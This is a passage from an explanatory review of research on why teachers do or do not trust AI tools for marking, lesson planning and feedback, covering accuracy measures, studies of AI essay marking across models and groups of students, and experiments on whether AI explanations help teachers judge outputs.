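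Teachers in this study and four others had three main reasons for not giving work to AI: they thought it might make mistakes, they could not check its output, or they felt a person should do the work however well software could do it. Making the tools more accurate would address only the concern about mistakes.

### Mistakes that teachers found

Teachers in Washington State kept an AI tool's comments on students' work but ignored or changed many of its scores. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, followed 21 secondary teachers and more than 600 students for seven weeks in spring 2025. The teachers tried out Colleague AI, a platform that marks work, writes feedback and talks with students, and they helped its developers improve it. Four of the paper's nine authors worked for the company that develops the platform.

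A marine biology teacher in the trial set an assessment worth 10 points, but the tool scored some students out of 20. Other teachers saw it deduct points for things the task had not asked for. Some students asked their teacher why such positive comments came with such a low score. Trust in the marking was lowest in maths and computer science and highest in English and Spanish, where teachers found the writing feedback clear.

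The comments also had faults. Of the 19 teachers who used the marking feature, 13 returned a form about it. With each teacher weighted equally, 57% found the comments useful to themselves or their students, 24% found them vague or unhelpful, and 18% found them incorrect or misleading. Teachers probably tolerated these faults better than scoring errors because they treated the comments as a first draft. A teacher can delete one bad sentence and keep the rest, but has to work out a score again if it is on the wrong scale. Even usable comments saved little time if they were not what the teacher would have said because, as one maths teacher explained, they had to be redone anyway.

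In *Shiksha Copilot*, a tool built on the language model GPT-4o drafted lesson plans for government schools in the Indian state of Karnataka. Before teachers saw the plans, 23 curators, a mix of experienced and student teachers, reviewed them. The curators edited 4.1% of 7,744 blocks of English text, and seven in ten of those edits changed only the formatting. Wrong answer options in multiple-choice questions were a common reason for the rest. In the Kannada translations, they edited 94.4% of the blocks. In one science lesson, for example, the software had used a word for spectacles instead of mirrors. A single reliability figure for the tool would therefore mislead teachers in either language.

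The curators also found the AI-written learning objectives superficial. For a lesson on the reflection of light, the draft objectives covered basic definitions and left out image formation and types of mirror. So teachers in Punjab who set objectives themselves may be avoiding a real weakness, at least in the models available in 2024 and 2025. A newer model might write good objectives, but teachers could still believe that choosing them is the teacher's job.

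For *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues asked 15 teachers and 16 students aged 12 to 18 in Germany about AI tutoring software. Few teachers or students there had used such systems in class, so the researchers showed each person eight storyboards about choosing tasks, forming groups, giving help and sharing data, each with a good and a bad ending. Both groups doubted that the software could judge what a student needed, and both wanted people to keep control. Students wanted some choice, with the teacher as a gatekeeper, and teachers wanted to be able to override the tasks the software assigned.

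One primary teacher's reason for wanting to change assignments during a lesson was that you can think a child will manage a task and then find that it is harder than you thought. Both teachers and software can misjudge difficulty in this way, so a teacher with that experience would want to make changes even if the software predicted difficulty as well as any colleague could.

### Output that teachers cannot check

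The teacher in Punjab who lets a chatbot write test papers knows that it makes many mistakes. In a twelve-question paper he once generated, only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests because he could check every question against the book and discard those that did not fit. He relies heavily on the chatbot for drafts, but does not rely on any question until he has checked it.

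Farooq and colleagues call this pattern standard-anchored delegation. A teacher hands over part of a task when something outside the AI, such as a textbook or an answer key, defines a correct result and the teacher can check the output against it. In marking, the standard is often a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding marks. A computer science teacher at a private school accepted AI marking of multiple-choice questions, but accepted it for other work only if the request included the full rubric. A physics teacher at a vocational institute also supplied marking criteria and then decided which of the AI's suggestions to adopt. The researchers conclude that teachers who accept AI marking require a rubric or criteria, but of the six teachers who accepted it, the paper cites only these two as stating that condition.

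A rubric makes grading mistakes easier to catch but does not prevent them. Colleague AI was given rubrics and still deducted points for things they did not cover. A teacher who has the rubric can see that such a deduction is wrong.

This safeguard weakens if AI writes the rubric too. In the Washington trial, over 60% of the teachers who returned the form used AI-generated rubrics, mostly with minor changes and never with major ones. *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026) describes workshops in summer 2025 where school teachers used one AI tool to generate a rubric for programming tasks and another to generate feedback. Afterwards, the teachers were more willing to adopt such tools, but they still had concerns about how freely they could edit the rubrics and whether the rubrics would apply fairly. A teacher who adopts an AI rubric without much thought can check that the scores follow the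 rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the right things.

Checking also takes subject knowledge. A science teacher in Punjab twice tried to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, and both lessons failed. The third attempt worked, after the teacher had gone back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI only once the topic is clear. A more accurate chatbot would give such a teacher fewer wrong explanations but would not make the teacher better at spotting the remaining ones.

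Teachers who are short of time may also question AI less. A maths teacher with classes of 50 to 70 students described losing a month of lessons to polio campaigns, elections and exam supervision, and expected colleagues who returned to such a backlog to stop asking whether AI's effect was good or bad. Based on the teachers' accounts, Farooq and colleagues rated institutional support for AI as strong for four of the five private-school teachers and none of the six government-school teachers. The teachers with the most to gain from saving time may therefore be the least able to check the AI's output.

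Some teachers save effort by checking only a sample of AI's output. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* surveyed 178 instructors at one US university in March 2024 about generative AI in general. One had ChatGPT summarise census data for a class, checked some of the answers and found that it did well on simple questions. That check gives the instructor evidence about similar requests, but not about harder ones. Another used AI for a skeleton lesson plan and gathered the teaching materials without it. Such habits were not widespread, since for each teaching task listed, between 64% and 76% of the instructors had never used AI.

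### Work that should come from a person

Three of the six government-school teachers in Punjab ruled out using AI to mark quizzes, even though a quiz with an answer key is about as easy to check as any schoolwork. The maths teacher with the large classes expected students to see AI marking as a shortcut. A social studies teacher considered marking one of the tasks that still needed the teacher's own effort. Both were concerned with what students would infer about their teacher from how the work was marked, so proof that the AI marked perfectly would not answer their objections.

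Government-school teachers also used AI less in general. None of the six accepted AI drafts of presentations, while all five private-school teachers did. The government-school teachers' reluctance to use AI for marking may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to use AI, but that can't explain why one man hands over his test papers to AI and still does the marking himself.

It is unclear whether students look for a teacher's effort. The one student Farooq and colleagues interviewed accepted AI wording in feedback if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but objected to feedback the teacher had pasted in without reading. On that view, a teacher could use AI for marking and still show effort by reviewing the result. One student is too few to settle the question, and the researchers suggest experiments with students and parents.

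Eleven of the 13 teachers refused to use AI for encouragement or emotional support. One said that a teacher is a mentor whom students copy, and that a teacher who used AI all the time would become a robot. The other two accepted AI drafts conditionally. One first told the chatbot what the message should convey about the student, and the other weighed its suggestions against the student's situation. For these two, the obstacle was missing information, which they could supply. Farooq and colleagues think the obstacle for most of the others was more likely that care counts only if it comes from the teacher. Researchers could test this by giving the AI everything a teacher knows about a student and seeing which teachers still refuse to use it.

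One biology teacher uses AI to analyse students' marks question by question, but he would not let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital. His stated reason was that the analysis could not take the illness into account. This is a worry about accuracy, though it could easily be mistaken for a belief that grading should be left to people.

The German teachers worried about their relationship with students. Some feared that more time on screens would mean less conversation, and one with 15 years' experience said that only a person can take away a student's fear of making mistakes. Many also thought students would trust AI more than their teachers. When a teacher forms groups, students may suspect a plan to separate the troublemakers, but they have less reason to suspect this when a computer forms them.

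But the students told Nagashima and colleagues that they trusted their teachers more, because teachers knew them and could see how they felt. One 16-year-old, however, disliked a current teacher and seldom spoke to them. The researchers warn that teachers who mistakenly believe otherwise might offer less help than students want. The students and teachers had no known connection, though, so the study does not show that any teacher misjudged their own class.

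Many of the US instructors' objections were unrelated to AI's accuracy. Some objected to its use of energy and water, the use of scholars' and artists' work without permission, or the treatment of workers who help train it. Others feared that students would stop learning to think and write. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse because students have more reason to give their assignments to a chatbot that does them well.

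Only two of the six statements in the survey's distrust scale are about inaccuracy or misinformation. The other four are about harm to students' skills, creativity, motivation and mental health. Suppose an instructor strongly agrees with those four (5 points each) and strongly disagrees with the two about accuracy (1 point each). The average is 22 ÷ 6, or about 3.7, which is above the midpoint of 3, so this instructor would count as distrustful despite having no doubts about AI's accuracy.

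The researchers use the term "blind distrust" for instructors who reject AI without experience of it or stated reasons. One had no experience with AI and forbade it in class. The label is less certain for another, who, when asked for positive examples of using AI, replied that there were none, that AI "does not belong here" and that the university should not be integrating it. This instructor gave no reasons, but the question had not asked for any. Refusing AI because of copyright or energy use is not a sign of poorly calibrated trust either, since evidence that the tool is accurate would not resolve those objections.

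### What usage records leave out

Usage records can correct what people say about themselves, but they are easy to misread. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the 1,043 teachers with access to Shiksha Copilot made 5,542 lesson plans from the curators' versions and changed only 85 of them (1.5%) on the platform. In interviews with 22 of the teachers, researchers heard that teachers adapted the plans in their heads and had no time to type in the changes, so the low edit rate doesn't show that they accepted the plans almost unchanged. Experienced teachers in particular drew on their own knowledge and on materials from colleagues. One maths teacher trusted AI to supply local examples but not to deliver effective lessons, because "it doesn't know the background of my students."

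Teachers also had an administrative reason to leave the plans unchanged. The authorities require written plans in a set format, and many teachers used the tool to produce that paperwork. About 61% of users made all their plans in a single day. A teacher who files a plan and then teaches something else has relied on the tool only for the paperwork.

Even the curators' edits are an uncertain measure of quality. Individual curators changed between 0% and 16.7% of the English blocks they reviewed, and edit rates varied more between curators than between subjects, so a low rate may partly reflect a lenient reviewer.

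The 406 teachers who answered surveys before and after using the tool came to use AI much more, but their reported trust in it barely changed. The share who had never used ChatGPT fell from 43% to 11%, while average trust in AI for education went from 5.41 to 5.45 on a seven-point scale.

The Washington records could be misleading in a similar way. In the median classroom, AI graded 92% of submitted work, but that figure includes any work for which a teacher or student requested AI grading, even if the teacher ignored the score.

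Liu and colleagues came closest to recording teachers' judgments of particular outputs. Teachers rated more than 140 AI summaries of students' conversations with the platform and found about two-thirds of them accurate without changes. They also noticed a recurring error in the platform's reports on individual students. The reports tended to describe curious students who spent their time testing what the AI could do as less engaged and in need of extra help, a mistake that teachers who knew these students could see.

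The researchers did not compare these teachers' judgments with an independent rating. They also had no independent check on the teachers' decisions to overrule the AI's scores. A teacher was plainly right to step in when the tool marked a 10-point task out of 20, but confirming that a teacher was right to change a 6 to an 8 would require a second marker.

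## How accurate and robust AI tools are at teachers' tasks

How much a teacher should trust an AI tool depends on how often the tool is right. Researchers usually test a tool's marking by giving it essays or exam scripts that people have already marked and comparing the two sets of marks. There are several measures of agreement, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

### Measuring agreement between two markers

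Suppose a teacher marks five essays out of 10, and three AI tools then mark the same essays.

| | Marks for the five essays | Exact agreement | Correlation | Average bias | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | | | | |
| Tool X | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0% | 1.00 | +1 | 0.80 |
| Tool Y | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 20% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Tool Z | 3, 4, 5, 6, 2 | 80% | 0.00 | −1 | 0.00 |

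Exact agreement is the share of essays that get the same mark from both markers. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of marks rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. Average bias is the tool's average mark minus the teacher's.

Tool X gives every essay one mark more than the teacher does, so its marks never match the teacher's but correlate perfectly with them. A teacher who knew this could subtract the extra mark. Tool Y gives the weakest essays too much and the strongest too little, and it has no bias on average only because these errors cancel out. Tool Z matches the teacher on four essays but gives the best one 2 instead of 7.

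Quadratic weighted kappa combines several of these concerns in one number. Researchers square the difference between the two marks for each essay and average the squares. They divide this average by the one they would expect if the tool's marks were assigned to the essays at random, and subtract the result from 1. For Tool X, the two averages are 1 and 5, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Because of the squaring, one error of five marks counts as much as 25 errors of one mark, which is why Tool Z scores zero. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing organisations generally accept values above 0.70 and regard values above 0.80 as strong agreement.

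All four measures treat the human mark as correct, but competent markers often disagree about essays. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a UK psychology degree in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses and was lower on optional ones. If two markers' marks each correlate 0.80 with an expert panel's marks, and their errors are unrelated, their marks will correlate only 0.64 with each other. A tool that always gave the panel's mark would correlate only 0.80 with either marker. The fair test is therefore whether a tool agrees with a human marker about as well as a second human marker would.

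### Psychology essays from three universities

Corsi and colleagues, a team led from the University of Cambridge, collected 761 pieces of undergraduate psychology work that staff at three UK universities had already marked. In March 2026, they had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the same work. They used a fifth of the pieces to choose the best prompt for each model and tested the models on the other 608. The table shows the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks.

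| University | Essays tested | Same degree class as human marker | Average gap (marks out of 100) | Rank correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The University of Cambridge's May 2026 announcement, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, said that AI matched the human degree class around half the time. That figure averages the three universities' percentages. The share across all 608 essays is only about 44%, because most of them came from Manchester Metropolitan, where AI matched the human class less often.

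At Cambridge, the models agreed with the human markers about as well as human markers often agree with each other. At the other two universities, agreement was near or below the bottom of the range for human markers. Corsi and colleagues later calculated that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, although the announcement had suggested that agreement varied because the spread of grades differed between universities. Even among essays with human marks in the 60s, the average error was more than twice as large at Manchester Metropolitan as at Cambridge. The assignments, the students' writing or the human marking could be responsible, but the study cannot separate their effects.

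Like Tool Y, all three models gave marks too close to the middle. On average, they gave first-class essays about 12 marks too few and essays with a human mark below 50 about 12 too many. If a human marker put two essays ten marks apart, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3.

Human error accounts for some of this bunching. Some essays with very high human marks were overrated, and a second marker would tend to mark those lower. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, checked for this effect using four sets of US school essays, each marked by two people. AI marks still bunched in the middle on two sets, but not on a third, and were too spread out on the fourth. Human error is unlikely to explain all of the bunching in the psychology study. If two human markers use the same spread of marks and correlate at 0.47, a ten-mark difference from one corresponds to an average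 difference of 4.7 marks from the other, well above the models' 2.5 to 3.

In the full paper, human markers, like the models, gave higher marks to essays that were longer and denser in information and to those with richer vocabulary. The university's announcement had said that only the models rewarded length, vocabulary range and complex sentences. Sentence complexity was the only feature that raised the AI marks without a detectable effect on the human ones. The models' marks did depend more on such features overall. Together with the university an essay came from, measurable features of the writing explained 32% to 37% of the variance in each model's marks, compared with 11% for human marks.

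### A handwritten exam with a marking scheme

One of the same models, Claude Opus 4.6, did far better on a handwritten exam. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, used it to mark a computer graphics midterm at a Saudi university, where students wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English. On 20 scripts, its totals correlated with his at 0.97 but were 0.68 marks higher on average (12.13 out of 20, compared with 11.45).

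These two results are compatible because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation, as with Tool X. But the difference varied a little, and AlGhamdi's figures imply that about 95% of the AI's totals would fall between 0.66 marks below his and 2.01 marks above. (His discussion states this range the wrong way round.) The pass mark was 10, so an extra mark or two could turn a fail into a pass.

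On the psychology essays, the same model's rank correlation with human markers was only 0.43 to 0.63, depending on the university. Differences between the exam and the essays probably explain much of this gap. A quarter of the exam marks were for multiple-choice questions, and a marking scheme listed the points required in the written answers. Each exam total also combined 20 separately scored items, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. An essay mark is a single judgement about a long piece of writing, with no such list of points. On the exam, kappa was 0.98 for multiple choice but 0.65 to 0.74 for the other types of question. It was only 0.26 and 0.15 for two items about screen refresh rates, where the AI tended to give marks for correct definitions that did not answer the question.

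The correlation of 0.97 is also somewhat inflated, because AlGhamdi, the only human marker, re-examined disagreements before calculating the results. He raised eight of his own scores to match the AI's and overrode seven of the AI's, mostly where it had been too generous, which brought the two sets of marks closer together. He made no such changes to another 15 scripts, which the AI marked twice. The correlations for those scripts were 0.95 and 0.93, and the AI's totals averaged 1.18 and 1.37 marks too high, about twice the average bias in the reviewed set. These 15 scripts are a better guide to what a teacher would see before any review.

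### Differences between subjects and types of work

How well AI tools mark also seems to depend on the type of work, even within one subject. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro marked physics work. On structured questions, the models ranked answers in roughly the same order as human markers, with correlations above 0.6. Correlations were above 0.83 for scientific plots but near zero for 55 scripts of short essays.

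The structured answers came from older AI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so real students' answers might be harder or easier to mark. Yeadon and colleagues also warn that human marks can be too unreliable to support strong claims about AI, so the human marking may partly explain the result for essays. When they showed the models sample essays with marks, the AI's average mark moved close to the human average, but its ranking of the essays did not improve. A department that checked only the average would have missed the ranking problem.

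Results for school essays are mixed. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 22 models on essays by US students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. Eighteen were open-weight models, which a school can run on its own computers without sending pupils' work to an outside company. On 1,000 essays, the best of these, GLM-5.2, agreed with human raters with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.745 between two human raters. The models' scores also bunched in the middle of the scale, and essays that human raters gave a 6 received an average of 4.

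The strongest commercial models did better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as a second human rater. This suggests that a current model may be able to match trained raters on school essays. However, Rangel and Davalos ran these models on only 50 essays, which is too few to be confident, and the plausible range for Fable 5.1 was 0.59 to 0.85.

Essay length complicates the comparison with human raters. Human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length, while the typical open-weight model's had 0.42. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to match lengths to scores, then predicted the remaining scores from length alone. These predictions agreed with the human scores at a kappa of 0.69, higher than for any of the open-weight models. Longer essays may actually be better, since able writers tend to have more to say. But if human raters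 give too much credit for length, a model that gives less will agree with them less often, even though it may be following the rubric more closely. Agreement with human raters is therefore an imperfect measure of accuracy, though it is the best available for most essays.

Whether AI marks more harshly or more generously than people depends on the model and the task. In a study of 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), two versions of ChatGPT gave higher marks than people on average. All three models in the psychology study gave lower marks than people, as did 12 of Rangel and Davalos's 18 open-weight models.

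Models may also do better on some parts of a rubric than on others. TUM's *AI as Essay Grader* (2025) describes a comparison of models with 37 teachers, who each rated German school essays on ten criteria. The models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1, often matched the teachers on spelling, punctuation and expression but had trouble with plot logic and structure. These models are now old, so the gap may have changed.

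### Repeated runs, prompts and new versions

Recent models usually give an essay a similar mark each time they mark it. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 essays five times, and the degree class stayed the same for 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model. In AlGhamdi's study, marks from two runs a week apart differed by at most 2 out of 20, and no script crossed a grade boundary. Hand-drawn diagrams were an exception, as only 5 of 15 scripts got the same score again.

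Having a model mark an essay twice is a poor check because it can repeat the same mistake. Asking a different company's model is only slightly better. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the May 2026 report on the psychology essays, found that the three models agreed with one another more closely than with human markers, though all three chose the same degree class for only 56% of essays. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% that Corsi and colleagues would expect if the models' errors were independent. The models' marks were closest to one another at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with human markers.

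The wording of the prompt affected some models more than others. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts, which differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they described the usual spread of grades, and how they told the model to arrive at a mark. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks across these prompts, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. Telling the models not to bunch their marks in the middle did not make any of them more accurate.

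The full rubric did not help any model either, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks. This may surprise teachers who accept AI marking only when the AI has a rubric, as two of those in Punjab do. Rubrics may help more with short answers, where they can list specific points. In an earlier study that AlGhamdi describes, ChatGPT-4 marked medical students' short answers too generously until the researchers gave it a rubric for each question.

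A wrong answer key can also do harm. When Yeadon and colleagues gave models false solutions to physics questions, the marks became less accurate because the models followed those solutions. Teachers therefore can't count on the AI to detect a mistake in the answer key.

Changing the model can affect scores more than changing the prompt. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed. On average, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. On US school essays, the gap between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

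Scores also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the Brazilian essays an average of 133 fewer points than Sonnet 4.5 did. If a school's marking tool switched from 4.5 to 4.6, pupils would seem to have got much worse even if their writing had not changed. Teachers might blame the pupils or their own teaching, particularly if nobody had told them about the switch.

### Different groups of students

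A tool that is accurate on average can still be unfair to one group. The best-known example involves GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Two researchers at the testing organisation ETS had it score 13,121 essays by US students in grades 8 to 12, using the same six-point guide as expert human raters. The journalist Jill Barshay describes their unpublished analysis in FutureEd's *New Evidence Affirms Teachers Should Go Slow Using AI to Grade Essays*.

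GPT-4o scored white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the human raters did. The gap was about 1.1 points for Asian American students, who averaged 3.2 from GPT-4o and 4.3 from the human raters. Neither GPT-4o nor the human raters knew any student's race or ethnicity.

Barshay suggests that the extra penalty for Asian American students may be connected with their high achievement. They had the highest human scores, and GPT-4o rarely gave top marks, awarding three 6s while the human raters awarded 732. If that is the whole explanation, students of other backgrounds with the same human scores should have lost just as much, which researchers could check. The penalty would be unfair either way, but the remedy would depend on the cause. Correcting GPT-4o's harshness at the top of the scale would help all strong writers, but a penalty for particular features of Asian American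 students' writing would need a different solution.

Older marking software erred in the other direction. ETS's e-rater scored essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher than human markers did, and a later system based on the language model BERT also scored Asian American students higher than human markers did. The GPT-4o result therefore doesn't show that today's models share the same bias, but it is a reason to test each new model for group differences. Removing names from essays may not prevent bias, because earlier research cited by Corsi and colleagues found that models can infer gender, race and first language from the writing itself.

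### Rare but serious mistakes

Good average agreement can also hide occasional marks that make no sense. No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, began by asking a language model to mark each piece of writing. The company reports in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that the models made "big and inexplicable errors" even when the overall figures were good. Its *Can you find the AI howler?* shows two pairs of scripts in which the AI gave the higher mark to the script that teachers had marked lower. The author later showed the pairs to other people, and all of them agreed with the teachers.

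An overall figure can easily hide such errors. Suppose a tool marks 1,000 essays with the same spread of marks as the five in the table above. It gives the same mark as the teacher on 990 of them but gives 2 instead of 7 to the other ten. Exact agreement is 99% and kappa is about 0.94, which most testing organisations would consider excellent. Yet any teacher who checked those ten essays would see that the marks were wrong.

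No More Marking now asks the AI which of two scripts is better and combines thousands of these choices into a scale. In four large assessments, the resulting scores agreed with 80% to 85% of human judges' choices. Two human judges agree with each other about 85% of the time. The company and its schools reviewed the largest disagreements, which made up about one in a thousand judgements, and concluded that the human judge had been wrong every time.

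This is encouraging, but the company sells the service. Its review also covered only cases where the AI and a person disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake they both made.

### Feedback, lesson materials and behaviour plans

Written feedback can be wrong even when the mark is right. AlGhamdi checked 400 of Claude Opus 4.6's comments on the handwritten exams and judged 95% of them accurate. The other 20 comments were spread over 20 scripts, an average of one error per student. The comments were least reliable on drawings, where only 3 of the 11 comments on lost marks explained the mistake correctly. AlGhamdi did all the checking himself, and a second reader might have judged some comments differently.

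Lesson materials are harder to score, because there is usually no human version to compare them with. Quality can also vary widely within one tool. In *Shiksha Copilot*, lesson plans needed far more correction in Kannada than in English. Even a low error rate adds up over a whole worksheet. If each question has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a 20-question quiz has only a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. That may be acceptable if the teacher will read every question, but not if they plan to print the quiz unread.

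Behaviour plans, which set out how staff should respond to a pupil's conduct, have no answer key. A teacher can check whether a plan fits what they know about the pupil, but would find it hard to spot bias in a single plan. A somewhat strict plan may look reasonable until someone compares it with the plan the tool writes for the same behaviour by a pupil with a different name. A test for bias would need many such pairs, because one pair could differ by chance.

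### The case for AI marking

Human markers have weaknesses that AI may not share. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac, 2025) reviews evidence of racial and gender bias in teachers' marking, and of a halo effect, in which a student's earlier work influences later marks. It also cites studies in which teachers marked differently before and after lunch, or became inconsistent during long sessions. AI doesn't get tired, and if it sees each script separately and without a name, the student's earlier work can't influence it. Olivos and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 70 handwritten sociology exams and recommended using AI as a second marker, with a person rechecking the exam when the two marks differ widely.

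The strongest evidence from ordinary teaching comes from *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025), which covers four US classes in 2023 and 2024. The instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers to each question, and GPT-4 used these as examples to mark the rest. GPT-4 marked 88% of the 3,080 short answers. Its marks matched students' performance on other questions about as well as the instructors' marks did, although this varied between classes.

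Students could ask for any answer to be marked again, but they did so for only 1.4% of answers, and slightly less often when GPT-4 had marked them. This suggests that GPT-4 rarely gave marks that students thought were far too low. The requests provide little evidence of how often marks were too high, since no student complained about a mark for that reason.

Evidence about AI marking goes out of date quickly, and old results can leave teachers with too little trust as well as too much. AlGhamdi cites a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 changed its letter grade on 40% to 45% of repeat markings. A teacher who saw that in 2023 and has avoided AI marking since would probably underestimate how consistent current models are. A teacher who knows only the GPT-4o results might also be surprised that Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other, although the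 comparison covered only 50 essays.

But newer models are not always better markers. In Rangel and Davalos's test, GLM-5.3 agreed with human raters less than GLM-5.2 did (kappa of 0.50 versus 0.60). Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the Brazilian essays more harshly than Sonnet 4.5 and agreed less with the human scores. A school that had tested Sonnet 4.5 and been satisfied would have trusted Sonnet 4.6 too much if it assumed the new model marked as well as the old one.

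## Experiments on whether explanations help teachers judge AI output

An explanation can make teachers more willing to accept an AI tool's output without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose teachers accept 80% of a tool's correct marks and 60% of its incorrect ones. If written explanations raise both figures by ten points, teachers rely on the tool more but are no better at telling correct marks from incorrect ones. Two early experiments focused on trust and acceptance.

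### Explanations and trust

Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), in *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis*, showed 59 trainee teachers an analysis by deep-learning models of what teachers and pupils say in lessons. They then gave 30 of the trainees explanations as well, while the other 29 continued with the analysis alone. The trainees who received explanations reported more trust in the models and more willingness to use them, and they did not find the work more mentally demanding.

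The chemistry teachers in the study by Feldman-Maggor and colleagues, whose trust rose with understanding, each judged several kinds of explanation. They understood explanations in terms of chemistry better than explanations in terms of data. Suppose a tool recommends that a student practise balancing equations. The two kinds of explanation might look like this:

- In data terms: "This student's answers to questions 3, 7 and 8 match those of a group of 14 low-scoring students."
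- In subject terms: "This student balances equations by changing the small numbers inside the formulas, which turns one substance into another."

A chemistry teacher can check the second explanation by opening the student's work. The teacher would need to know how the tool forms its groups and why those three questions matter to check the first. Explanations in subject terms might therefore help teachers catch wrong recommendations and make right ones more convincing. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues also found that whether teachers adopted such tools depended on their views about teaching and on how much work a tool might save, neither of which has much to do with whether a recommendation is right.

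Neither study's abstract mentions a comparison between right and wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues started from the concern that teachers distrust and underuse models they cannot understand. If that is the problem, more trust is an improvement as long as the analysis is right.

### Written reasons and highlighted words

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best*, controlled how often the AI was right. They asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants first studied guidelines that define effective praise as sincere, specific, and focused on effort instead of ability. "Good job" would fail, while "You kept checking your steps until you found the slip" would probably pass. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

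Participants judged 20 pieces of praise with each of five interfaces. One had no AI. The second showed GPT-4's label, "effective" or "not effective". The other three added a written reason, highlights on the words GPT-4 classed as meeting the standard, or both. In each set of 20, the researchers arranged for 16 of GPT-4's labels to be right and 4 to be wrong.

| Interface | Tutors: agreed with right labels | Tutors: agreed with wrong labels | Tutors: correct overall | Tutors: seconds per item | Others: agreed with right labels | Others: agreed with wrong labels | Others: correct overall |
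|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 52% | 70% | 6.7 | 78% | 54% | 71% |
| Label only | 79% | 66% | 70% | 5.9 | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Label and written reason | 84% | 75% | 73% | 10.3 | 89% | 80% | 75% |
| Label and highlighting | 80% | 65% | 71% | 11.1 | 90% | 79% | 76% |
| All three | 84% | 72% | 73% | 11.9 | 92% | 84% | 77% |

In the row without AI, "agreed" means that people happened to give the same answer as a label they never saw. Chen and colleagues count every shared mistake as over-reliance, but this row shows how often tutors make the same mistakes without AI. Tutors gave the same wrong answer as GPT-4 75% of the time when they had its written reasons, and 52% of the time when they had no help from it. The AI therefore accounts for about 23 percentage points, 14 from the label alone and 9 from the written reason.

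Written reasons also made people more likely to accept right labels. Among tutors, agreement with right labels rose from 79% to 84%. Across all 95 participants, written reasons had statistically significant effects on agreement with both right and wrong labels. Right labels were four times as common as wrong ones, so tutors' gain in accuracy on right labels slightly outweighed their larger drop on wrong ones. In a set of 20, a tutor with written reasons got about 0.8 more answers right where GPT-4 was right and about 0.4 fewer where it was wrong. Neither written reasons nor highlighting had a significant effect on overall accuracy. If tutors reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would lower their accuracy once the AI was right less than about 64% of the time.

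These results resemble the hypothetical case at the start of this section. The gap between how often tutors agreed with right labels and with wrong ones was 23 points without AI, 13 points with the label alone and 9 points with a written reason. The reasons led tutors to agree more often overall and, if anything, made them slightly worse at telling right labels from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues describe earlier research by Morrison and colleagues that suggests one cause. When people saw a right answer with a flawed explanation, most tried to make sense of the explanation and did not doubt the answer. People who read reasons this charitably will often fail to notice when a bad reason signals a wrong label.

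Highlighting had no significant effect on reliance in either direction. One possible reason is that GPT-4 highlighted only words that met the standard, and three of its four mistakes in each set were failures to recognise good praise. It may have highlighted little or nothing on those items.

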